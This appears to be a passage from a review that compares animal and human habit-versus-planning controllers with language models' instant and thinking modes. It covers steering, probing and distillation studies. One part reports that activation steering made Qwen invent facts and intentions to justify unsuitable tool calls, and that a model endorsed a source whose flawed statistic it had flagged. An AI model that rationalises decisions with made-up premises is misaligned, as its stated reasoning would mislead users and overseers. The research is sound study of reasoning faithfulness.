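Each item has only two possible choices, so when instant mode and thinking mode disagree, exactly one of them is right. They disagreed on 18.3% of the reasoning items, and thinking mode was right about nine times out of ten. On ordinary chat they disagreed on only 4.5% of items, and thinking mode was right not much more often than instant mode.

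Many of the instant errors seem to come from the order of the responses. Jayarao and colleagues presented each pair in both orders. On reasoning items, the instant verdict stayed the same in 76.4% of pairs, compared with 96.4% for thinking. A verdict that changes with the order must be wrong in one of the two orders, so the 23.6% of pairs with changed instant verdicts produce errors on 11.8% of judgements, roughly half of all the instant errors. In these cases, the instant mode favoured whichever response came in a certain position, so it had no settled preference for reasoning to overrule.

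On safety items, a written list of criteria helped more than thinking did. The list raised the instant mode's accuracy from 84.2% to 95.3%, while thinking reached 87.7%. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was no better than chance on safety items or difficult chat items in either mode.

The gap between instant and reasoned answers depends on the task. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-32B got 96.1% of 2,417 examples exactly right in instant mode and 97.6% in thinking mode. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) examined multi-document questions that DeepSeek-V3.2 answered better with thinking. In 38.4% of these cases, the instant answer had failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in 27.7% it had missed the most relevant one. Reasoning seems to help most when the answer depends on comparing pieces of information.

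Reasoning before answering can also make answers worse. Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, tested models on 100 questions that are easy for people but invite a wrong first response. One asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres away to get a boat repaired. The right answer is to sail, because the boat has to be there too. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 3.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for Claude Opus 4.6. But GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 26.7 points on questions about everyday physics, and Claude's fell by 20 on questions that depend on the scope of a word.

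Tang attributes the losses to overthinking, in which the model starts with a correct answer and reasons its way to a wrong one. The evidence for this is thin, because each category has only five questions. Tang reports ten runs per question but also 300 responses per model, which would mean three runs per question, and the percentages are consistent with three. If there were three runs, a loss of 26.7 points is four answers out of 15, which could come from just two questions. The results suggest that thinking doesn't help uniformly, but they don't suggest that any particular type of question is better answered at once.

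*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) likewise found that turning on thinking did not improve safety behaviour overall.

### Instant answers that contain reasoning

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* that instant answers often contain written reasoning, contrary to the assumption behind all these comparisons. They gave 500 mathematics problems to Qwen3-8B in instant mode and counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which usually mark a change of mind. These words appeared 646 times. The thinking block was empty, so the model was reasoning in the visible answer. An older Qwen model without a thinking mode never used such words. When another language model classified samples of instant answers from three Qwen3 models, it found reasoning in 92% to 100% of them.

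The prompt in their printed example asks the model to reason step by step, so some visible working is expected. Training comparable models is a better test. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one base model on direct answers alone, on reasoning alone, or on both, with 80,000 examples each time. On the 500 problems, the model trained only on direct answers got 53.1% right and used an average of 430 tokens. The hybrid model, trained on both, got 77.4% right in instant mode but used an average of 2,971 tokens, and it got 86.1% right in thinking mode. Much of the instant mode's higher accuracy may come from reasoning it was supposed to leave out.

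On competition problems, the same hybrid's instant answers were short and contained almost no such words. The hybrid solved 5% of the problems in instant mode and 29.3% in thinking mode. The gap in accuracy between the modes was far larger where the instant answers contained less reasoning, but these problems were also harder.

Changing the training reduced the leakage but did not end it. The most effective method trained the model on reasoning first, then on a mix of reasoning examples and direct answers, with more direct answers than usual and different questions for each mode. This cut the average instant answer from 1,085 tokens to 585 and the count of reflective words from 5,917 to 522. Wang and colleagues suggest that learning to reason and learning to answer briefly interfere with each other when done together, but they did not test this directly.

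Much of the same team then tried separating the modes in the network itself. In *Path-Lock Expert*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced the feed-forward block in every layer with two copies, one for each mode. The flag in the prompt determines which copy the model uses for the whole answer, and each copy learns only from examples in its own mode. The other components, including attention, which relates tokens to one another, remain shared. The researchers trained the model by imitation on 27,000 examples per mode, without reward.

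They compared this design with an ordinary hybrid that started from the same version of Qwen3-4B and learned from the same data. On the competition problems, their design reduced reflective words in instant mode from 6.01 to 0.35 per answer and raised accuracy from 35.3% to 44.7%. It also shortened the average answer from 8,665 tokens to 4,101, which is still several pages of text. The standard Qwen3-4B hybrid used even fewer reflective words in instant mode, 0.17 per answer, but its answers averaged 12,506 tokens, so the number of reflective words is a poor measure of how much a model reasons.

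The improvement suggests that shared weights contribute to the leakage. But even with this design, the instant mode still works through hard problems at length. At least in mathematics, the "instant" and "thinking" modes of most hybrids are better understood as shorter and longer reasoning than as two separate processes. Madur's verdicts are closer to real instant answers because the prompt specified that the judgement come before the reasons.

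### Training reasoned answers into direct ones

Developers can train a language model to imitate the answers it reaches by reasoning, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learns to imitate the results of its search. They have the model answer many questions in thinking mode, remove the chain of thought, and train it to give the same final answers directly.

The judging experiment indicates the most this could achieve. If the model with 4 billion parameters learned to reproduce its reasoned verdicts perfectly, its instant accuracy would rise by 14.9 percentage points on reasoning items and 0.8 points on ordinary chat. On reasoning items, it would gain the 16.58% that it judged correctly only after thinking and lose the 1.72% that it judged correctly only in instant mode. Developers who know the correct answers can avoid this loss by discarding reasoned answers that are wrong.

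The Path-Lock training data used such a filter, although its direct answers came from the instant mode of a much larger model, not from reasoned responses with the reasoning removed. Wang and colleagues kept only answers that were correct, short and free of reflective words. After this training, the instant accuracy of a model based on Qwen2.5-7B on the 500 mathematics problems rose from 59.9% to 83.2%. Its average answer length fell from 703 to 614 tokens, so longer reasoning cannot explain the gain. An ordinary hybrid trained on the same data reached only 63.6%. Good direct examples can thus greatly improve fast answers, but the size of the gain depends on the network trained on them.

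The same training left accuracy on graduate-level science questions at about 30%, while the average answer grew from 775 tokens to 3,857.

Direct answers are also limited because a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. A chain of thought adds tokens, so the model can compute more and use intermediate results it has written down. With enough examples, a model might learn to answer 17 × 24 at once, but multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes many dependent steps, and no set of examples could cover all the possible pairs. The Leela chess network had similar trouble with long checkmates when it played without search. Distillation should therefore end disagreements between direct and reasoned answers on familiar or simple questions, but not on questions that depend on long calculations.

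### Comparison with habit and planning

| | Habit and planning | Instant and thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Physical basis | Partly separate brain regions | The same weights, with or without a chain of thought |
| Role of reward | Can train cached values directly and tells the planner what outcomes are worth | Comes late in training, after text prediction and imitation |
| Slow process | Predicts outcomes and evaluates them | Writes text that may predict outcomes, apply a rule or check a calculation |
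| Timing | Both can be active during one choice | One mode produces each answer |
| Arbitration | A process in the brain | Often a setting that the user or developer chooses |
| Learning from use | Each action can change a cached value | The weights stay fixed until someone trains them again |

Only one mode runs at a time, so the instant mode cannot delay or override a reasoned answer the way an old habit can delay a new response. The two modes share weights, which may already make one answer more likely when the reasoning begins, but comparing final answers cannot show whether this affects the reasoning. Leakage, in which training in one mode changes what the other produces, is closer to interference.

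Fixed weights also make a disagreement between a language model's immediate and reasoned answers look more persistent than it is. The model can give the same wrong immediate answer a million times. Unlike a rat that keeps pressing a lever for worthless pellets, it gets no further training from its errors, so this repetition is not persistent conflict.

An instant answer isn't necessarily model-free either. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), a network trained by a model-free actor-critic method on a version of the two-step task showed the pattern of choices usually taken as a sign of planning. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) found the same pattern in GPT-3, an early language model. GPT-3's training text may have included descriptions of the task, but even so, both systems' fast responses took account of the task's structure. The instant mode's habit-like speed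 doesn't mean that it stores the values of actions.

### A devaluation test for a language model

Outcome devaluation would test more directly whether the instant mode behaves like a habit. Suppose developers use reward to train a model on a text game in which a blue door leads to silver coins, worth 5, and a red door leads to copper coins, worth 1. The model learns to choose blue. They then train it on separate text that doesn't mention doors, until it reliably reports that silver has become worthless. They then offer the two doors again in each mode, without revealing which coins the model receives.

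If the thinking mode switched to red and the instant mode still chose blue, the result would resemble that of an overtrained rat. Comparing this model with one for which silver kept its value would show whether devaluation caused the switch. Varying the amount of reward training would show whether practice makes the instant mode less sensitive to devaluation. Announcing the change in the prompt would make the test much easier, because the warning would directly affect the next token.

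The instant mode might also fail because it cannot combine two facts, that the blue door leads to silver and that silver is worthless, without writing them down. Weak planning can look like a strong habit here, as it can in the slips-of-action task. The developers could check by teaching the model that a third door also leads to silver, without ever rewarding it for choosing that door. If the instant mode avoided the third door but still chose the blue one, reward training would be the likely cause.

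No one appears to have published such a test, though several experiments come close. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) gives an agent many interchangeable tools and changes without notice which group of them works. This changes what an action achieves but not the outcome's value, and the agent can learn from its failures. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) measures how long models keep a goal after it has stopped being the best one, and finds that most differ from people. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes swapping the internal signals that accompany good and bad finds in a maze, but the swap comes with new training, so a model could relearn its choices. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) adapts one of Tolman's rat experiments and reports that models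 improve somewhat after exploring without reward.

A different kind of experiment shows that a model can fail to use relevant knowledge it has. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave models claims backed by impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too small for the number of people surveyed. When Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed one such business claim alone, it identified the flaw every time. When the claim was one of four conflicting sources, the model questioned the statistic in its reasoning in only 15.4% of trials, and it still endorsed the source in 65% of the trials where it did so. Like an overtrained rat, the model did not act on a flaw it could recognise in another setting. But the researchers had not first rewarded it for trusting that source, and it failed even when it reasoned, so the result is not evidence of a habit that planning could correct.

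If the instant mode kept choosing the blue door, developers could test whether the conflict persists by resuming reward training with silver worth nothing. The training would have to include instant choices, because a model that always reasoned first might never make the choice that needs correcting.

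## Whether a language model's early answer shapes its reasoning

To find out whether a language model's immediate answer interferes with its reasoning, researchers have to see which answer the model favours while it is still reasoning.

### Forcing an answer at every step

In forced answer completion, researchers let a model finish its reasoning, then cut that reasoning off after each sentence in turn. At each cut, they add the marker that closes the thinking block and the opening words of an answer, and let the model complete the answer.

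Suppose a model writes six sentences about a multiple-choice question, and its forced answers are B, B, C, B, D, D, D. The first B is its answer before any reasoning. The answer switches three times: to C, back to B, and then to D after the fourth sentence, where it stays. C lasted only one step and may be noise, so researchers also count switches after filtering out such brief changes. Here that would leave only the switch from B to D.

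*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to several open models. On Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote about 760 more tokens on average after the last change. These figures, which exclude brief changes, show that the results differed greatly between tasks.

| Task | Queries | Answer changed | Tokens after the last change |
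|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 1,000 | 33% | 867 |
| Maths | 500 | 77% | 1,193 |
| Writing a search query | 1,000 | 37% | 107 |
| Choosing a tool | 1,000 | 1% | 856 |

The overall figure of 32% is low partly because the model almost never changed its choice of tool and maths supplied only a seventh of the queries. Reasoning also mattered more than that figure might suggest. When Datta and colleagues cut off nearly all of it, accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points on maths and 15 on multiple choice.

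An answer can also be stable without being right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the model got 5.2% right, but its answer never changed on 39.2% of the questions. It must therefore have started with a wrong answer and kept it on at least a third of all the questions. The early answer may have prevented better reasoning, or the model may have been unable to find a better one. We cannot distinguish these explanations from forced answers alone.

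### Reading and changing a decision before the reasoning starts

At each point in a text, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called its activity. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers that researchers fit to predict something, such as the model's eventual answer. If a probe can predict the answer from activity before the reasoning starts, that activity already contains information about the answer, but the model may not be using it. Activation steering tests whether changing the activity changes the answer. Researchers subtract the average activity before one decision from the average before the opposite decision, then add a multiple of the difference to the model's activity as it runs.

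Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether two models would call a tool, such as a weather service, or respond without one on two sets of test questions, When2Call and BFCL. More than 90% of the time, probes applied before the first word of reasoning ranked a random case that ended in a tool call above a random case that did not.

They then steered each model towards or away from tool use in cases where it had originally done the opposite. Steering flipped 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and test. An unrelated steering direction flipped none. The table gives the results for the strongest steering, with 100 cases in each direction.

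| Model and mode | Test | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, instant | When2Call | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, instant | BFCL | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, thinking | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, thinking | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

When experimenters planted an inclination in Qwen, the model was easier to steer if it reasoned. The steering continued throughout the response, so a longer chain of thought gave it more chances to influence the model. The result therefore does not show that reasoning makes a model less able to resist an early inclination.

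When steering changed the model's choice, its reasoning often justified the new one. In one case, a user wrote "play baby Shark" and the only available tool was for setting the volume. Qwen explained without steering that it could not play the song, but with steering it reasoned that the user must want the volume tool and set the volume to 100.

Two other language models compared the reasoning with and without steering. They agreed on how to classify 58 of the When2Call cases in which steering made Qwen call a tool. In 53 of these, the reasoning contained invented facts, settings or intentions that supported the call, and in the other five it acknowledged a constraint but dismissed it. The large share of inventions may partly reflect the task, since it is hard to defend an unsuitable tool call without inventing something. When steering stopped Qwen from calling a tool, its reasoning more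 often became longer and more hesitant.

Steering could also lengthen the reasoning without changing the decision. In When2Call cases where Qwen called the tool despite steering against it, its reasoning grew from an average of 208 tokens to 477. This resembles the delay in people's correct responses when an old habit competes with a new rule. But GLM's reasoning did not grow in the same situation.

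### Early answers that reasoning can override

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found similar effects in five models trained to follow instructions but not specifically to reason. The models wrote out their reasoning on four yes-or-no tasks. Before the models began reasoning, probes ranked a "yes" case above a "no" case at least 98% of the time on two of the tasks, spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour. On logical deduction, where written reasoning generally helped most, the figure was only 69% to 88%, with 50% expected by chance.

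Steering changed many answers, and the reasoning went wrong in several ways. Sometimes a model invented a premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Sometimes its conclusion contradicted its premises. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that they were. The written reasoning cannot explain that answer, but an early decision may not be the cause, because Cox and colleagues also steered the model while it wrote the final answer and may have changed the answer directly.

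Without steering, the early answers were easier to change, though the models could often answer without their reasoning. When Cox and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with an ellipsis, it changed its answer at most 20% of the time in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But when the researchers substituted misleading reasoning, every model changed its answer on more than half of the anachronism questions.

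Steering had hardly more effect than random pushes on GPT-OSS-20B, a model trained to reason. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models depend more on what they write. But Esakkiraja and colleagues left this model out of their steering tests because its architecture requires a different technique, so the weak effect may instead be due to the steering method.

### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, made the model answer after every sentence of its reasoning and measured its confidence each time. They call the sentence with the largest rise in confidence the commitment boundary. If confidence is 0.20 before the first sentence and then 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.92 after each of the next four, the boundary is the third sentence.

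The rise in confidence was usually abrupt. On one set of maths problems, GPT-OSS-20B's largest rise was typically 4.6 times its next largest. This model reached the boundary 43% to 68% of the way through its reasoning, depending on the problem set, while a Gemma model reached it at only 13% to 23%. The models often expressed doubt or rechecked their work afterwards, but this rarely affected their confidence.

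These results do not show that models usually keep their first answer. Scalena and colleagues excluded every case in which the model was right without reasoning, so only cases where reasoning helped remain. Before the boundary, models sometimes became confident in one answer and later replaced it with another, which suggests that the reasoning affected the final answer.

The researchers also changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition problems. When they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed 20% of its numbers, the final answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. When they kept the full text and changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it stayed the same in 95%. When they changed half the numbers, these rates fell to 27% and 72%. Later reasoning therefore mattered much less, but damaging it could still change the answer.

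### Answers copied from the text

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) tested models during generation and found that they had committed early to their final answer in fewer than 5% of cases.

Garcia also challenges experiments that damage part of a finished chain of thought to find out which steps matter. On school maths problems, damaging the last third of the reasoning cut Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy from 97% to 21%, but that part usually ended with a line such as "The answer is 24". When Garcia removed this line first, the same kind of damage reduced accuracy only from 96% to 92%, so the original experiment had mostly measured where the answer appeared in the text.

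In another test, the same model gave the right answer 95% of the time after reading wrong reasoning that ended with the right answer, but only 40% of the time after reading correct reasoning that ended with a wrong answer. A model with 32 billion parameters almost never followed a wrong final line. In smaller models, however, an answer that stays the same when earlier steps are corrupted may be copied from the last line, so it is not good evidence that the model decided before it reasoned.

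This problem could affect forced answers taken after the reasoning has started. If the reasoning includes "so x is 42", the model's confidence in that answer may jump because it can copy the 42 at that step and every later one. Probes and forced answers from before the reasoning starts are not affected, because there is no reasoning to copy from. Cox and colleagues also kept the implied answer out of their misleading reasoning.

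The experiment with changed numbers may have the same weakness. If the answer is stated before the boundary, changing numbers there can alter that statement, while changing numbers after the boundary leaves it intact. A better test would remove every explicit statement of the answer before damaging either part.

### How task and model affect the results

Differences between tasks explain much of the apparent contradiction. A model can often choose a suitable tool as soon as it has read the request, so its first choice needs no revision. Garcia's maths problems require several dependent steps, and Qwen 2.5-3B solved only 6% of them without reasoning, so it rarely had a correct early answer to commit to.

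Models also differ on the same task. On the maths questions that Datta and colleagues used, Qwen3-30B-A3B never changed its answer, even briefly, in 31% of cases, compared with 8% for GPT-OSS-20B at medium reasoning effort. Scalena and colleagues likewise found that the position of the commitment boundary depended more on the model than on the task. They contrast this with Boppana and colleagues' finding that difficulty mattered. One possible reason for the difference is that Scalena and colleagues excluded problems a model could solve at once, which would have removed many of the easiest ones.

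### A rival controller or a first estimate

A language model's early answer could act as a rival controller that keeps favouring one option regardless of what the reasoning finds, much as a Pavlovian bias favours approach regardless of whether approaching is rewarded. It could also be the first estimate of a single process that revises its answer when necessary. Under both accounts, probes should detect an answer before the reasoning starts, and answers to easy questions should rarely change.

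The invented justifications seem to be evidence for a rival controller, but experimenters created that conflict by steering the model unusually strongly. At the strongest setting for Qwen, Esakkiraja and colleagues added 12 times the average difference in activations between cases with and without a tool call. When they added four times the difference, they flipped at most 16% of Qwen's decisions. These experiments show that a bias can distort reasoning, but not that a model's own early answer is strong enough to do so.

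The maths results better fit the view that an early answer is a first estimate, because the models often abandoned their early answers and became much more accurate by reasoning. For quick decisions such as tool use, the evidence is consistent with both accounts.

Cox and colleagues suggest steering a model while it reasons but stopping before it gives the final answer. This would show whether steering works through the reasoning, but the steering would still distort the reasoning itself. To separate the two accounts, experimenters could stop steering before the first word of reasoning. On yes-or-no problems that the model nearly always solves by reasoning, they would steer it towards the wrong answer at the end of the prompt, use a forced answer to confirm that the steering had worked, and then let it reason without steering. Later tokens could still draw on the altered activity in the prompt,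 so a planted answer could influence the reasoning.

If the planted answer is only a first estimate, the model should drop it once its reasoning contains decisive evidence against it. A model in which the planted answer acts as a rival controller should instead make up premises to support that answer, or reason to the correct result and still give the planted answer. A short delay before the model drops the answer would fit either explanation, because a single process may also need some evidence before it abandons a confident estimate.

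## Controller conflict as a rational use of limited computation

A deflationary view treats disagreements between all the controllers described so far as differences between rough and exact estimates. Careful thought takes time and effort, so an agent with a single goal should sometimes use a quick, rough method and sometimes a slow, exact one, and the two will sometimes give different answers. If a language model's early answer is only a first estimate, it conflicts with the reasoned answer no more than a guess that a wall is four metres long conflicts with a tape measurement of 3.87 metres.

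In cognitive science, this view belongs to a programme called resource rationality, which explains human thinking as the best use of limited computing power. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) sets out the general case, and the journal published it with commentaries from other researchers.

### What a computation is worth

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the idea a precise form in work published in 1991:

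value of computation = expected gain from a better choice − cost of finding it

Suppose an agent is about to take the action with the highest cached value. Ten seconds of planning have a 0.2 chance of changing its choice, and a changed choice would bring 3 more units of reward on average. The expected gain from planning is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. If the agent could otherwise earn 0.05 units a second, planning forgoes 0.5 units, for a net gain of 0.1, so the agent should plan. If it could earn 0.1 units a second, planning forgoes 1.0, for a net loss of 0.4, so it should act at once.

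The agent has the same goal and beliefs about the action in both cases, but its time is worth more in one than in the other. Thinking that doesn't change the choice gains the agent nothing by this measure, even if it greatly improves the estimate. So it can be rational for the agent to keep a cached value it knows is slightly wrong.

### When a rat should stop planning

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray applied this reasoning to lever pressing in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011). As in the uncertainty model, the habit system stores a distribution over each action's value, but here the arbitrator uses the distribution to calculate how much the agent would gain, on average, from learning the exact value. It runs the planner only if this gain exceeds the average reward per second multiplied by the time planning takes.

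For example, suppose a rat knows that grooming is worth 4. Early in training, pressing the lever might be worth 3, 5 or 7, with equal probability. The average is 5, so the rat would press if it didn't plan. If planning reveals the lever's exact value, it would change the rat's choice only when that value is 3. The rat would then gain 1 by grooming instead, so the expected gain from planning is about 0.33. If planning takes two seconds and time is worth 0.05 a second, planning uses time worth 0.1, so the rat should plan. After long training, the possible values might be 4.5, 5 and 5.5. All of them are higher than the value of grooming, so the rat would press anyway and gain nothing by planning.

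In simulations, the agent was sensitive to outcome devaluation after 40 training trials but not after 240, and it stopped deliberating after about 100. This fits the behavior of rats, which often pause at a maze junction and look back and forth between the arms, but do so less with practice.

The speed-accuracy model also explains why rats with two levers for two foods stay sensitive to devaluation. If each lever is worth 4.5, 5 or 5.5, learning the exact value of one still raises the expected reward by about 0.17, because the two levers are so close in value. The earlier model, in which the less uncertain controller wins, ignores how close the alternatives are. Giving rats two foods, one clearly more valuable than the other, would distinguish the models, since only the speed-accuracy model predicts that this difference will make habits form.

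Another prediction is that an overtrained rat will ignore devaluation at the start of the test and then begin to plan again before it ends. The test provides no food, so the average reward falls and the rat forgoes less reward by taking time to plan. The cached values of the two actions also move closer together, which further favors planning.

On this account, the overtrained rat is like a driver who no longer checks for roadworks on a route that has been clear for years. Not checking is a good policy that occasionally goes wrong. As in the uncertainty model, the arbitrator cannot detect the exception because it relies on cached values, which the illness did not change.

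In their model, Keramati and colleagues assume that the planner always has perfect information. They acknowledge that arbitration can go wrong when this assumption is false, for instance after verbal instructions that change the planner's accuracy but not the cached values.

### People plan more when planning pays

Testing whether people weigh the computation planning takes against its benefits requires a task in which planning earns more. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) showed in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* that planning brings almost no advantage in the two-step task. In the earlier worked example, the better first choice was worth 0.57 and the worse one 0.53, so even a perfect planner gained only 0.04. The payment probabilities also change slowly, which gives a caching controller time to adjust, and a single win or loss reveals little about them. Among 197 people, those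 who planned more did not earn significantly more (correlation 0.10).

Kool and colleagues therefore designed a new task with two starting screens, each showing two spaceships. Every spaceship always flies to the same one of two planets, and each planet gives a number of points that drifts over time. If a planet gives many points after a trial that began on the first screen, a planner will also head there from the second. A caching controller won't, because it learns separate values for the spaceships on each screen. Among 184 people doing this task, planning correlated with the points they earned at 0.55.

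*Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, by Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), then varied the stakes. A cue at the start of each trial showed whether the points earned on that trial would be multiplied by five. People planned more on high-stakes trials in the new task, but not in the original one. If they had simply tried harder when more money was at stake, they would have planned more in both tasks.

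Kool and colleagues suggest that the brain keeps a running estimate of how much reward each controller earns in the current task and subtracts a penalty for the effort of planning. Suppose planning earns 6 points a trial, habit earns 5.2, and the penalty is 1 point. After the penalty, planning is worth 0.2 points less than habit on an ordinary trial, but 3 points more when the stakes are multiplied by five. If both controllers earn the same, as they nearly do in the original task, raising the stakes doesn't give planning an advantage.

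Arbitration by uncertainty cannot explain this result, because larger stakes don't make either controller's predictions more accurate. The speed-accuracy model could explain more planning at high stakes if the cue multiplied the possible gain but not the reward forgone while planning. It would then predict the same increase in the original task, because planning in the model always finds the true values. The original task showed no such increase, but this is a null result, and the two tasks differ in several other ways.

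People also plan less when planning is harder. In *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol*, Kool, Gershman and Cushman mixed trials that needed one choice with trials that needed two choices in a row to reach the same planets. Among the 98 people in the analysis, the average weight on planning was 0.70 for the single choice and 0.50 for the first choice in the two-choice trials.

A second experiment tested whether people were able to plan two steps ahead. It gave them ten seconds per choice instead of two, and more practice with the routes. On 12 special trials, one planet held a diamond worth 200 points, while ordinary trials were worth at most 9 points. Fifty-four people made the right first choice on all 12, so they knew the routes and could plan along them. They still planned less on ordinary two-choice trials, which suggests that they were saving effort.

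The third experiment is harder to reconcile with a finely tuned calculation. The researchers changed the payments so that planning brought no advantage on either kind of trial. People again planned less when planning was harder, but the weights were still 0.61 and 0.47. An agent that knew planning took effort and brought no benefit would not have planned at all. Two hundred trials may have been too few for people to learn this, or people may have started with a general expectation that planning helps.

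Kim and colleagues found that people generally planned more with four options than with two, which seems to suggest the opposite. But extra options leave people with less experience of each one, which makes cached values less reliable. The added benefit of planning may therefore outweigh the added computation, whereas an extra step mainly adds computation.

### How many systems are worth having

These experiments assume two controllers, but an agent could have one method of intermediate speed, or ten. In *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths start from the problem that the ideal amount of computation for every decision is itself too hard to compute. An agent can approximate the ideal by choosing among a few ready-made systems. With more systems, the agent can match its method to each problem better, but choosing among them becomes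 harder.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose easy, ordinary and hard problems are equally common. The table gives each system's reward minus a penalty for its thinking time.

| Problem | Quick system | Medium system | Slow system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Ordinary | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Hard | 0 | 4 | 6 |

The best single system is the medium one, which averages 4.67. The best pair is the quick and the slow, which average 5.67 if the agent always picks the better of the two, and all three together average 6. If having to choose lowers the average by 0.5 for each system after the first, the results for one, two and three systems are 4.67, 5.17 and 5, so two are best. If the reduction is only 0.2 per extra system, three are best, and if it is 1.2, the agent should use only the medium system. An agent that met only ordinary problems would also need just the medium system.

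In *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories*, Milli and colleagues conclude that the best number of decision-making systems depends on how varied the environment is and how hard it is to decide which system to use. They find a plausible range of conditions in which the best design has a fast system that doesn't deliberate at all and a slower, more accurate one that does. Having two systems that disagree is therefore not necessarily an accident of evolution. However, this shows only that such a design can be optimal, not that the brain has it for this reason.

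The same reasoning allows mixtures of planning and cached values. People can plan a few steps ahead and rely on cached values for what follows. When they do this, they plan less deeply under time pressure, which *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal-directed spectrum* attributes to a trade-off between speed and accuracy. For an agent that can adjust its planning depth this way, the "two systems" are only the extremes of a range.

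### Language models that decide when to reason

Each token of reasoning takes a language model a measurable amount of time and computing power. In a judging experiment by Jayarao and colleagues (2025), thinking raised accuracy by at least 14.9 percentage points on reasoning items and difficult chat, but by at most 3.5 on safety and ordinary chat. If a correct judgement is worth 1 and a chain of thought carries a penalty of 0.05, the model should reason about the first two types and answer the other two at once.

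A model could learn this policy from reward. Developers would let its first token determine whether it reasons, reward correct answers, and subtract a small penalty for every token. At 0.0001 per token, a 500-token chain of thought would reduce the reward by 0.05. The same reward would then train the instant answers, the reasoned answers and the choice between them. A known weakness of this training is that if instant answers happen to earn more reward early on, the model may almost stop reasoning and never learn on which questions reasoning would have earned more.

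Another approach is to put the choice outside the model. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a router that sent each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. Disagreement between two separate models is less puzzling than disagreement within one, but the router makes the same trade-off as an arbitrator in the brain.

Deciding when to stop reasoning is as important as deciding whether to start. In the experiment by Datta and colleagues (2026), Qwen3-4B wrote about 760 tokens after its last change of answer. With the same penalty of 0.0001 per token, these tokens carried a total penalty of 0.076, so they were worth writing only if they had at least a 7.6% chance of turning a wrong answer into a right one. The model could not know that its answer would not change again, so writing some of them may have been reasonable. Reasoning can also lower accuracy, as it did for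 Tang's models (2026) on some types of question, and then its value is negative even without a penalty for tokens.

### Interference, and errors the agent can recognise

The cost-benefit account explains well which controller an agent uses, but it is less able to explain cases where both controllers are active and one interferes with the other. A rough estimate should at least be better than a guess. In the experiment by Hardwick and colleagues, however, the old response that people gave under time pressure was certain to be wrong, whereas a random guess among the other three responses would have been right a third of the time.

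A habit that sometimes interferes with an agent's goal can still be efficient on average. Suppose that preparing the practised response in advance saves 0.2 seconds on 95 trials out of 100 and adds 0.5 seconds on the other five. The agent saves 19 seconds and loses 2.5, so it should prepare the response every time. This is a good explanation of why interference exists, but on each of those five trials the agent would still do better without the prepared response, which delays or displaces the one that serves its goal.

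People can limit this kind of interference to some extent. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, participants had 600 milliseconds to respond in a task where a practised sequence sometimes matched the goal and sometimes opposed it. Modelling suggested that at least half of them adjusted the habit's influence to the situation. Disagreement between controllers may also help an agent decide when to think. The review *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* describes the expected value of control theory, in which competing responses, recent errors and larger incentives all indicate that more careful control is worth the effort.

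Pavlovian bias seems less responsive to incentives. *High stakes slow responding, but do not help overcome Pavlovian biases* reports a preregistered experiment in which 55 people did a version of the Go/NoGo task for high or low stakes. If the bias were an estimate that people accept to save effort, higher stakes should have led them to correct it. They responded more slowly when the stakes were high, but were no better at overcoming the bias. The stakes may still have been too small to justify the effort of suppressing it. That explanation is harder to apply to the pigeons that lost food by pecking the key, since leaving the key alone requires no lengthy calculation once a bird has learned what pecking does.

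Errors that an agent recognises while making them pose a more basic problem for this account. The value of computation bears on whether to look for a better answer. Once a unified agent has found one, it has no reason to go back to its rough estimate. Someone who has measured a wall at 3.87 metres does not order four metres of shelving because she first guessed four. Yet Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes questioned an impossible statistic in its reasoning and then endorsed the source anyway, and a commuter can notice mid-turn that she is heading for her old office.

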